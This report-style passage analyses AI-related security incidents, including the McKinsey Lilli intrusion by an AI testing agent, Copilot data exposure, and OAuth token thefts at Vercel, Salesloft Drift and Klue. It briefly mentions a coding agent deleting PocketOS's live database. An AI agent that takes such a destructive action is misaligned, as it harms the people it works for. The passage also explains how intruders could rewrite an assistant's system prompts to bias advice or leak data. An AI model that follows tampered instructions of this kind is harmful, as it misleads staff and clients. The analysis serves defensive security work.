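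An employee might ask Copilot what people in their role usually earn. If the employee has permission to open a private salary spreadsheet, Copilot can retrieve it even though the employee doesn't know its name or location. The employee hasn't tried to get around any restriction and may not realise that the file was private. A log would record this as authorised access.

A determined employee might have found the file with an ordinary search, but the company had in practice relied on nobody looking. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that, without DLP rules, Copilot processes every document a user can access, whatever its classification. The rules depend on labels, so they are weakest for old files like this one, which the manager may never have labeled.

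Microsoft offers two main ways to deal with such files. An administrator can limit a whole site to members of one group, which shuts out everyone else, even people with an old link. Or the administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot without changing its permissions. Hiding a site is less disruptive because staff can keep using it, but anyone with the old link can still open the spreadsheet. Limiting the site to a group applies least privilege, though someone has to work out who needs access.

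NHS England advises organisations to check what data Copilot could reach, and to restrict personal data, before they adopt it. Checking years of shared files can take far longer than switching on an assistant, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to check them afterwards.

### Why the remedies differ

A clear policy and a safe internal tool are a reasonable response to the Samsung leaks. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* describes both. The group asks staff who want to use AI to choose Copilot Chat over other tools because of its security measures, and forbids them to enter patient or confidential information. Employees who followed those instructions would not repeat the leaks at Samsung.

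The same instructions would not have prevented the Copilot fault. An employee could label an email correctly, use only the approved assistant and ask it an ordinary question, and still get a summary that the company had tried to block. DIGIT notes that Microsoft had promoted Copilot Chat as a secure way for staff to use AI at work.

Customers could not fix Microsoft's code, but they could have caught the fault by repeating Redmond's test with a harmless labelled email in each folder. They would have to keep running the test, because Microsoft updates the service and an update can break a rule that worked at launch.

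A customer could also switch off the feature. The European Parliament blocked built-in AI features the same week that the fault became widely known (Willing, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*). A less drastic option is a label setting that stops Office programs from sending an item's content to Microsoft's connected services. In June, Microsoft extended this block from selected services to all of them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). The setting also disables suggested replies and text predictions for those items, along with some of the DLP checks in the older version of Outlook.

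The Copilot fault also has no known link to a mandate. The error was in Microsoft's code, and nobody with knowledge of it has said that an employer's order to use AI contributed. As with EchoLeak, it is unknown which affected customers had adoption mandates. The Liverpool group's announcement only permits use, since it applies to colleagues who "feel the need to use AI". Microsoft had also turned on email summaries in Copilot Chat by default for more users from August 2025 (Microsoft's *MC1124564*), but that setting did not require anyone to use them.

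Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, came closest to blaming pressure to adopt AI. He said that "under normal circumstances" organisations would switch off such a feature until their governance caught up (Ground News' *Microsoft Copilot Chat Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool*). His remark suggests that many organisations no longer feel they can wait, but he was commenting on the industry as an outsider and did not describe an order at any particular company.

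## McKinsey: an internal assistant reachable without a login, March 2026

An approved internal assistant can keep confidential material out of public chatbots, but it also gathers that material in one place. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that, without logging in, it had reached the database behind Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it quickly. CodeWall used an ordinary web flaw rather than prompt injection, and the language model mattered because of the material McKinsey had stored in its database.

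### What Lilli held and how McKinsey promoted it

McKinsey started work on Lilli in March 2023, the month of the Samsung leaks, to give staff a safe alternative to ChatGPT as soon as possible. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes a one-week proof of concept, a first version that took about five weeks, and a test with 200 users. Every employee had access by October.

Lilli answers questions using the firm's own research. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack in early 2025 that the firm had processed all of its knowledge for retrieval. Staff also use Lilli to plan strategy, analyse data and prepare presentations for clients. *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that staff may also use ChatGPT, but may enter confidential client data only into Lilli. That rule guards against a leak like Samsung's,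 but it also sends the firm's most sensitive questions to a single system.

About a year after the launch, 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and sent more than 500,000 prompts a month, according to McKinsey. Management wanted more use, so leaders made a point of using Lilli themselves and, according to McKinsey, sent "personalized emails encouraging colleagues to engage with the platform". *McKinsey challenges graduates to use AI chatbot in recruitment overhaul* (The Irish Times, January 2026) reported that some graduate candidates had to use Lilli in an interview, to replicate how the firm expects its consultants to work. McKinsey also offers clients a version of Lilli's architecture, so, like Amazon with Kiro, it had a commercial reason to want its own staff to use the tool heavily.

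### How the testing agent got in

Most of what is known about the intrusion comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March. CodeWall sells security testing by AI agents. Its founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. CodeWall emphasises that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with published rules for outside security researchers.

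On 28 February the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where software accepts a particular kind of request. Twenty-two of them did not require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database and had a SQL injection flaw.

Lilli's developers applied the usual protection, keeping commands separate from data, to only part of each request. A request resembles a completed form, with a label for each box and the text the user typed into it. Lilli's software sent the typed text separately from the database command but copied the labels straight into it. This causes no trouble while the labels come from Lilli's own pages, but anyone can write a request by hand and put database code where a label belongs. Databases generally can't take the labels as separate data, so a developer has to check each one against a list of permitted names.

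Lilli's error messages repeated the labels, which revealed the flaw. Across 15 attempts, further error messages exposed more of the command's structure, until the database returned live data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the database within two hours. Price said the model usage cost $20.

The agent used a second common flaw, in which an application returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether that person is allowed to see it. CodeWall says the agent could read individual employees' search histories by combining the two flaws.

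An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), calls this sequence plausible and technically sound but doubts the two-hour figure, because getting data out through such a flaw is usually slow. CodeWall published neither the requests it sent nor any screenshots. There are good reasons to withhold the requests, but it could easily have published redacted evidence of the scale.

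### Data within reach and data taken

CodeWall says the database gave access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searched.

These are probably counts of what the database held, not what the agent copied. Copying 46.5 million messages in two hours would have meant about 6,500 a second, and CodeWall says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and its scope. The message count is believable because it averages 1.5 million a month over the roughly 31 months since Lilli's rollout. That would be 750,000 prompts a month if each one received a reply, which fits McKinsey's own figure of more than 500,000 and growing. The number of accounts is well above McKinsey's staff of about 40,000, so it presumably includes former staff.

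The figure for files is more doubtful. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were in separate storage and "never at risk", which would mean the agent reached only a list of file names. Even a file name can reveal a planned takeover, and CodeWall says the names were sensitive in themselves. It also says they came with download addresses, but it doesn't report downloading a file.

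The assurance about files also does not cover the 3.68 million passages. A retrieval system normally makes documents searchable by splitting them into passages and storing copies of those passages. Anyone who gets into the search database can therefore read much of the documents' text, even if the original files are safe. CodeWall describes these passages as decades of McKinsey's research, and McKinsey has not publicly addressed that claim.

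McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) reports that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no sign that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had opened client data or clients' confidential information.

CodeWall's figures describe what an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey's statement concerns what somebody opened. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* points out that both could be true and that neither shows that someone took the data. The search histories are the hardest to reconcile. An employee's identifier is not client data, but a consultant's searches could easily include a client's name, and McKinsey hasn't explained how it classified them.

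McKinsey's finding also depends on its logs, and the firm did not say how far back they went or whether they would show someone reading the database through this flaw. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and McKinsey published its conclusion ten days after CodeWall's first email. Still, nobody has reported a theft or produced any stolen material.

Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to challenge the figures, which mildly supports them, though a company may correct parts of a post without vouching for the rest.

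### Instructions that an intruder could rewrite

According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, the developers' standing instructions to the model. CodeWall lists 95 sets of prompts and model settings. Because the flaw let an intruder change data as well as read it, an intruder could have replaced those instructions with a single request. CodeWall does not report changing any.

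An intruder could have instructed Lilli to understate a certain kind of risk whenever a consultant asked about an acquisition. The answer would have looked normal, and the consultant might have passed the advice to a client. Other instructions could have removed limits on what Lilli disclosed, or made it add confidential details to text that staff would paste into outside documents.

Rewriting the system prompt would be more powerful than an attack like EchoLeak, which affected one employee at a time, because the new text would arrive as the developer's own instructions in every conversation that uses the prompt. Training a model to distrust text from emails or web pages would not help, because the model would be right to treat a system prompt as coming from the developer. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, considers the damage that could follow to be the AI-specific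 part of the incident, rather than the method of entry.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* notes that a company can record every change to a database and compare its prompts with approved copies. CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" is therefore too strong. It is not known whether McKinsey took either precaution.

Least privilege would have limited the damage considerably. The endpoint only saved searches, so its database account needed permission only to add rows to one table. If CodeWall's report is right, the account also had access to the prompts and the whole chat history. System prompts change only when developers revise them, so McKinsey could have kept them with the program's code, where a colleague would review each change and the search feature could not alter them.

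### Why earlier tests had not found it

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which didn't find it either. Price sells an alternative to these methods, and McKinsey has not confirmed his account of its tests. But scanners probably would miss the injection, because most put hostile text in the boxes of a form and leave the labels alone.

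That explains only the subtler half of the failure, because an endpoint that needs no login is much easier to find. A tester could have sent a request to each of the roughly 200 documented endpoints without logging in and seen which ones answered. Some endpoints are supposed to answer, such as the one that displays the login page, so a person has to decide which are mistakes. With 22 to check, that would take perhaps an afternoon.

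McKinsey's published accounts do not make clear what its reviewers did. McKinsey lists security among five criteria for its early decisions and mentions a team for safety and security. The tests it describes in detail measured answer quality and usage. It mentions no penetration test, but a promotional article would probably omit one even if it had taken place.

In *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News (unrelated to the security site The Hacker News), an anonymous commenter claiming inside knowledge gave a more specific explanation. They wrote that McKinsey requires an outside penetration test before any launch, even to a small group, and that Lilli had been reachable only from the company's private network at least a year earlier. They didn't know when that had changed, but guessed that a senior partner had pushed to open it up. Another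 commenter wondered whether the firm had done so for the recruitment interviews.

None of this is verified, but a change of this kind would explain how a tested system could fail so badly. An endpoint without a login exposes data to colleagues while it is on a private network, and to everyone once it is on the open internet, even if the code hasn't changed. A test done before the move would have to be repeated.

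### Similar flaws in other AI platforms

CodeWall next used its agent against McKinsey's two main rivals, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes a BCG endpoint that ran any database command a stranger sent it. According to *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent found a working username and password in code that the platform's website sent to every visitor's browser. The agent then reached 9,989 conversations with an AI chatbot, including questions from clients' staff about their competitors.

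According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, both firms fixed the flaws, but Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scope, and BCG said the affected system was isolated and held anonymised, public data. CodeWall says BCG's system also held the names of 399 employees, matched to the cases they worked on.

CodeWall's successes at three famous firms are good advertising, but they don't show how common such flaws are, because CodeWall picked the targets and hasn't said how many others its agent tried. The security company Wiz provides better evidence that they are common. It examined 3,074 internet-reachable installations of LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes a company's requests to AI providers and holds the keys to its accounts with them. In 294 installations, nearly 10%, the administrator's key was still the example one, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1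 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026).

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks in which criminals exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. EchoLeak and similar prompt-injection flaws have no known victims, so a company that worries only about prompt injection may be neglecting the more likely attack.

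### The mandate link and the repair

McKinsey promoted Lilli heavily, but the evidence for an adoption mandate is thin. The rule about client data restricts which tool staff may use for it but doesn't require them to use AI. According to McKinsey, Rodney Zemmel, who led the firm's technology practices, said its AI transformation had "clear targets", but he didn't say whether any applied to individuals. No source reports a usage quota or a performance criterion. The interview test comes closest to an incentive, but it applied to job candidates in a pilot.

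No one with confirmed knowledge of the events says that pressure to adopt AI contributed. The Financial Times wrote that the hack underscores the risks of rapid adoption, and CodeWall argues that routine security reviews can't keep up with the speed of development. Both are general judgements from outside the company. McKinsey built Lilli quickly, but no source dates the flaw to its first weeks.

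The anonymous commenters on Hacker News blame a different incentive. They say McKinsey judges its staff, including developers, on their impact on clients, so people leave internal projects as soon as they can and nobody maintains the software. If that is true, Lilli was neglected because the firm rewarded other work, which is close to the opposite of an AI mandate. The link between the failure and a mandate is weak, though McKinsey's promotion of Lilli probably did put more data at risk, since each additional user added messages to the database.

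The login requirement on the 22 endpoints was the first control to fail. According to CodeWall's timeline, it emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and the next day McKinsey closed those endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development version of the system offline. CodeWall says it verified that the endpoints were closed.

McKinsey has not said whether it moved the system prompts out of the shared database or reduced what the search feature's account could change. Its statement about the investigation covers only access to client data. An earlier intruder could have rewritten Lilli's instructions without opening any client records, and McKinsey has not said whether anyone checked for such changes.

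## Vercel and Salesloft Drift: stolen access that had been granted to AI tools

In the Vercel, Salesloft Drift and Klue breaches, thieves used valid OAuth tokens stolen from companies that sell AI tools. These tokens let one application act in a user's account on another service. CodeWall, by contrast, got into McKinsey's database through endpoints that required no login. Nobody has reported a theft through the flaws in Copilot, Agentforce or Lilli, but criminals obtained data in the Vercel, Salesloft Drift and Klue breaches.

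### From a game cheat to customers' secrets

Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building them. It was valued at $9.3 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026). The product involved was the AI Office Suite, which Context.ai, a much smaller company, released in June 2025 and describes in its *Security Update* (2026). Anyone could sign up to have AI agents build documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

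According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the attack began in about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and stole login details. The employee had reportedly downloaded scripts for cheating in the online game Roblox. In March the attacker used the stolen details to enter Context.ai's servers and copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of the Office Suite.

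Trend Micro, a security company, first dated the intrusion to June 2024, which would have meant it lasted 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across all of Vercel.

Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut the servers down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. If Context.ai had revoked every token in March as a precaution, it might have cut the attacker off. But Trend Micro places the first use of the Vercel employee's token in March, so even a prompt response could have come too late.

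Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the attack in a bulletin that it updated until October. The attacker took over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for companies, then got into the employee's Vercel account and finally into internal systems. Vercel hasn't explained how each step led to the next. The attacker may have found passwords or sign-in links for other services in the employee's mail and files, but there is no public evidence of which route the attacker took.

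The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs. They often include secrets such as a database password or the key to a payment service. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the value back later. The known thefts involved variables without that mark. According to Trend Micro, the setting was off by default, so a database password stayed readable unless the developer marked it as sensitive.

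Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* describes the stolen credentials as unencrypted, but Vercel says the attacker decrypted them. Vercel is more likely to be right, since it knows its own systems, but its version is hardly more reassuring. Encryption that protects data on a stolen disk does much less against an intruder inside a system that routinely decrypts it. Vercel has since announced "stronger defaults" for environment variables but did not specify them in the bulletin.

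Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but it has not published a total. Trend Micro estimates that one project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, and each secret among them may give access to a different service. The affected customers may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel told them to replace the exposed secrets and warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

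One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that had existed only in Vercel. If the report is right, at least one secret had leaked before customers knew to replace it. This is a single report, though, and Vercel also found some compromised customer accounts that it believes were unrelated to this breach.

A seller on a criminal forum claimed to be offering Vercel's source code and records of about 580 employees. Trend Micro treats this claim as unverified. Because the attackers moved so fast, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped them. In its bulletin, Vercel repeats the point about speed but not the suspicion about AI.

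### Why a stolen token gets past passwords and second factors

An employee who connects an application to a Google account logs in with a password and usually a second factor, such as a code from their phone. When the application later uses its token, Google checks only that the token is genuine and covers the request.

Google doesn't ask for the password or the code again because the employee has already supplied them. This lets software work while its user is busy or asleep. An agent would be nearly useless if it needed a code from someone's phone before opening each file. But a thief with a copy of the token doesn't need the password or the code either.

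The access token expires quickly, often within about an hour, but an application usually also gets a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for months or until somebody revokes it. A thief who has the refresh token, and any credentials the application needs to use it, can do the same, even after a password change. Companies rarely check these grants after first approving them, according to Trend Micro. Many Google Workspace plans keep the relevant logs for only six months by default, so a company investigating an old grant may find no record of who approved it.

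Stolen tokens are also hard to notice. Security teams often look for strange logins, such as a string of wrong passwords or a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, but using a stolen token doesn't produce a login. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) covers a series of thefts from Salesforce customers, including those through Drift and Klue, and reports that the activity often looked the same as legitimate use. Microsoft, which sells software for this purpose, recommends monitoring what each application does after it connects. A sales tool that reads a new kind of record or connects from a new address deserves attention even if its token is valid.

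### The setting that would have blocked the grant

A Google Workspace administrator can choose among three settings for applications that the company has not reviewed. The default lets employees connect any of them, and the application can then request any of the user's data that the company hasn't restricted. A stricter setting allows only those that request just a name, email address and profile picture, which is enough for signing in. The strictest blocks every application until an administrator approves it.

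Either of the stricter choices would have kept the AI Office Suite from getting broad access to the Vercel employee's account. Context.ai says that Vercel's configuration "appear[s] to have allowed" the grant. Context.ai has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the grant went through, so no setting blocked it. Vercel doesn't discuss this in its bulletin. It may have chosen to let employees connect whatever they liked, or may never have changed the default.

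Blocking everything can be unpopular at a company where people try new tools every week. Google lets administrators accept requests from employees whose applications are blocked, and approve an application for specific kinds of data only. An administrator could have let the Office Suite create presentations, for example, without letting it read mail. A company can also allow applications by default and restrict only the riskiest permissions, such as reading all of a user's mail or deleting files.

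Restricting a service also cancels old grants, because Google then revokes the tokens of any application the company hasn't marked as trusted. Useful tools can stop working too, so an administrator first needs an inventory of the ones people depend on.

This was the first control to fail at Vercel, but probably not the only one. The attacker got from one employee's account to systems that could decrypt customers' secrets. Vercel hasn't said what the employee's job was or how much access it required, so it's hard to tell whether the account had excessive permissions or the attacker found another weakness.

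### Salesloft Drift: one vendor's tokens, hundreds of companies

Reviewing each application before staff can connect it doesn't help much when the company wants the connection. Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, acquired it in 2024, and those businesses typically connected it to their Salesforce data, according to The Record. Drift stored the tokens for those connections.

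Salesloft reports in its *Trust Center* that attackers got into its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's cloud servers and obtained the customers' tokens. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later dated the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's summary of Mandiant's finished investigation doesn't either.

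The thefts from Salesforce began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to a Google advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted the records in a customer's database, then exported large numbers of them, including details of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. Afterwards they searched the copies for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

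Support cases are a good place to look for passwords and keys, because customers who can't get something to work may paste them into a request for help, much as Samsung's staff pasted source code into ChatGPT. The thieves could have used what they found to break into other systems, though Mandiant told CyberScoop in August that it had not seen this happen in its investigations.

The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

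These statements can all be true. Google counted organisations that the attackers might have reached, and many victims have no reason to announce a loss of sales contacts. Seven hundred may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) also puts the number in the hundreds. The company, itself a large security firm, lost mostly business contact details, internal sales account data and basic support case data.

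As with Vercel, the first description of the breach was too narrow. Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

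On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and the attacks stopped, according to Google. Customers had to reconnect the product, but the companies didn't have to work out which tokens the thieves had. Context.ai could have done the same seven months later.

Customers could have protected themselves by setting Salesforce to accept the token only from Drift's internet addresses. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses, according to Salesloft, so this restriction would have blocked the requests that the attackers sent through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It wouldn't stop an attacker who sends requests from the vendor's own servers. Narrower permissions would have helped in that case too, since a chatbot that collects sales leads probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases.

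### Klue, June 2026

The same method kept working. Microsoft describes a similar campaign in November 2025 through applications made by Gainsight, and another in June 2026 through Klue, which gathers information about competitors for sales teams. Martin's *Another OAuth hack* describes Klue as an AI platform that lists about 500 customers.

On 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to the part of Klue that connects to customers' other services, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). That gave the attacker the customers' OAuth tokens. The next day Salesforce warned Klue about suspicious activity, and Klue replaced the credentials the same morning. CrowdStrike couldn't establish how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token.

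FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. They include LastPass, Recorded Future and Snyk, which all sell security products. The thieves took business contacts, support cases and business reports, then sent extortion emails to victims.

Salesforce raised the alarm within about a day, whereas the thefts in the Drift case ran for at least ten days. But automated scripts can export a lot of data in a day. Klue has since banned the type of GitHub token that the attacker used. Salesloft did the same after the Drift breach, so the danger was public knowledge about nine months before the theft from Klue.

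### Whether these are AI failures

None of these breaches depended on a flaw in a language model, and there are no reports of prompt injection. *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth hoarding problem*, by the agent-security company Arcade, blames an old pattern in which an outside application stores many users' long-lived tokens and becomes a target for thieves. Forrester, a research firm, attributes the Vercel breach to companies trusting more connected software than they can secure. Microsoft explains the Salesforce thefts as abuse of trusted connections and does not treat AI as a factor.

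Drift fits this view well. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes a platform with dozens of AI agents that research accounts and identify buyers. But Salesloft said its AI agents for this work were not affected. The attackers wanted Drift's connection to Salesforce, which a chat window with scripted answers would also have needed.

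The argument for calling it an AI failure is stronger for Context.ai. A scheduling application needs access to a calendar, but nobody can predict which files or messages an agent will need if it does whatever office task its user types next, so the easiest design is to ask for access to everything at the start. The vendor also has to hold the token so the agent can work while the user is away. A large part of the Office Suite's appeal was that it could act across a person's applications, and that same access made its tokens worth stealing.

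AI tools also often come from young companies whose products are still changing. Context.ai now calls the integration "experimental" and has closed the product. Trying out a small vendor's presentation tool may be fine, but it's risky to let that vendor hold credentials for other companies' email.

There is less evidence for the general claim that AI tools request more access than other software. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai has published the exact permissions behind "Allow All", and the analyses of the breach don't compare AI tools with ordinary ones. The claim rests on how agents work, but agents don't have to request broad access. A vendor can build an agent that requests access to one folder when a task requires it, although this would interrupt the user more often.

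On balance, the Vercel breach belongs with the cases of excessive permissions. An employee connected an AI tool, the Office Suite, to company systems with far more access than it needed to make a presentation. Calling Drift and Klue AI tools does little to explain their breaches.

### The mandate link

There is some evidence that Vercel's management was pushing AI, but none that connects the push to the breach. Notion published a promotional account of how Vercel uses its software. According to that account, Vercel's staff had been automating their work with AI "from the bottom up, without a mandate". After the 2025 winter holiday, the chief product officer, Tom Occhino, told the company how much he had built with AI over the break. Management then turned the habit into a company-wide effort, with the principle that "Every Vercelian now builds software".

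*Meet your new customer*, an undated newsletter from the venture capital firm Notable Capital, gives Rauch's standard for everyone from junior staff to executives as "100% agent proficiency". SaaStr's *How Vercel runs on AI agents* reports that Vercel has built hundreds of agents for its own use, including one that handles 93% of customer support inquiries without human involvement.

It is uncertain whether Vercel had an adoption mandate at the time of the breach. Rauch's standard applied to everyone, which comes close to a mandate, but there are no reports of a usage quota, a performance-review criterion or a penalty, and he may have set the standard after the breach.

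The employee's sign-up date is also unknown, but it falls between June 2025, when the Office Suite came out, and March 2026, when the attacker stole the tokens. The company-wide effort had not begun for more than half of that period. The effort was also about building agents, not connecting an outside office suite to a work account. Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer, so management doesn't appear to have bought the tool and told people to use it.

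The link to the mandate is weak. No one with knowledge of the events has said why this employee signed up for an agent. Someone who felt they ought to be using agents might well have done so on their own, but so might someone who was curious or had a presentation due.

No source mentions an adoption mandate at Salesloft, at Klue or at any of their affected customers. A usage target would also have mattered less than it could with Copilot, where each extra question was another chance for a malicious email to take effect. Once a company had connected Drift to Salesforce, the thieves could copy the company's Salesforce records no matter how much its staff used the chatbot.

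## Whether adoption mandates made these failures more likely

Amazon and Meta had clear adoption mandates when their failures happened. The table compares them with the other cases and adds PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026.

| Case | Kind of failure | Mandate in force? | Who says it contributed? | Mandate link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
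| Amazon, Cost Explorer, 2025 | Excessive permissions | Yes | Nobody directly, though a senior vice president reportedly acknowledged incomplete AI safeguards | Moderate |
| Amazon, shopping site, 2026 | Wrong advice from an AI tool | Yes | Same as above | Moderate |
| Meta, forum agent, 2026 | Data exposure after an agent's wrong advice | Yes | Nobody | Weak |
| EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak, 2025–26 | Prompt injection | Unknown, many customers | Nobody | Absent |
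| Samsung, 2023 | Data leakage | None reported | Nobody | Absent |
| Copilot and labelled emails, 2026 | Data leakage | Unknown, many customers | Nobody | Absent |
| McKinsey, Lilli, 2026 | Missing login and SQL injection | Little evidence of one | Nobody with confirmed knowledge | Weak |
| Vercel, 2026 | Excessive permissions and a stolen token | Uncertain | Nobody | Weak |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025, and Klue, 2026 | Stolen tokens | None reported | Nobody | Absent |
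| PocketOS, 2026 | Excessive permissions | None reported | Nobody | Absent |

Nobody with confirmed knowledge of any of these failures says a mandate contributed. This is weak evidence against a link, because an engineer who rushed a change to meet a usage target has little reason to admit it, and companies seldom publish their internal investigations. The three failures at Amazon and Meta are also weak evidence for a link, because reporters watch both companies so closely that their staff policies and outages tend to become public.

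The closest thing to an insider's account is Gergely Orosz's report in *The Pulse* about other incidents at Meta. According to Orosz, a developer there attributed some SEVs, Meta's term for serious incidents, to what looked like careless use of AI to write code. To the developer, a colleague behind one SEV seemed to have cared more about producing a lot of code than about the product's quality. This is one person's impression of a colleague's motives, and the report doesn't identify the incidents.

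### How a mandate could lead to a failure

A simple model helps to separate the possible effects. The expected number of failures is

$$F = n\,q\,(1-c)$$

where $n$ is the number of actions that employees and agents take with AI on important systems, $q$ is the chance that an action is harmful, and $c$ is the chance that a control stops a harmful action. The purpose of a mandate is to raise $n$. If nothing else changes, failures rise in proportion, even though each action is as safe as before. The more serious accusation is that mandates also raise $q$ or lower $c$. If $n$ doubles and $c$ falls from 90% to 80%, the number of failures quadruples.

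A mandate could raise $q$ because usage targets count all use, whether or not it is safe. An engineer who spends an hour checking an agent's work adds nothing to a token count, while one who leaves several agents running overnight adds a lot. Orosz spoke to a Microsoft engineer who always tries the agent first and watches it fail, even when doing the work by hand would be much faster. The engineer does this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, that people produce whatever behaviour an incentive rewards. But Luria thinks most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, so companies have a reason to offer one.

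Controls could weaken because reviewers have more to read. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%, to 3.2 times the earlier number. If the same people reviewed them in the same number of hours, each change would get, on average, less than a third of the review time it got before. The real effect may be smaller because software can do some of the reviewing. Neither Meta nor Amazon has published figures on review time.

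Employees may also grant an agent more access than it needs because working out the right permissions takes time. A one-week deadline like Coinbase's makes this more tempting. But people also do this without a deadline. The Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All" is not known to have been ordered to use the tool, and many experienced users of Claude Code turn off its approval requests.

Salesforce is a better example of a company relaxing a control to encourage use. An engineer there told Orosz that a desktop widget showed each developer a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some engineering groups had also removed their upper spending limits to "remove any friction from the development process". Those limits protected a budget, not data, but a company could make the same argument against an approval gate, which deliberately slows work down.

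Refusing a risky tool can also endanger an employee's job. At Coinbase, some engineers who had not set up the assistants lost their jobs. The Microsoft engineer was fairly new and worried about job security. Someone in that position is unlikely to tell a manager that an agent shouldn't have access to the customer database.

### Pressure on the people who approve AI

Security and IT staff can face the same problem when executives want a product approved. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision makers surveyed had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven said the concerns were "extreme" but were overridden to keep up with competitors and internal demand. Trend Micro's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026) puts the figure for Australia at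 19%.

This is the most direct evidence that the people who are supposed to assess AI are pressured to adopt it, but the respondents included business managers as well as IT staff. TrendAI, the Trend Micro business that commissioned the survey from Sapio Research, also sells AI security. "Pressured" could mean anything from a direct order to a few impatient emails, and the people who felt pressured may still have refused. Trend Micro does not report whether organisations where people felt pressured had more failures than others.

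### Competition over tokens at Meta and Amazon

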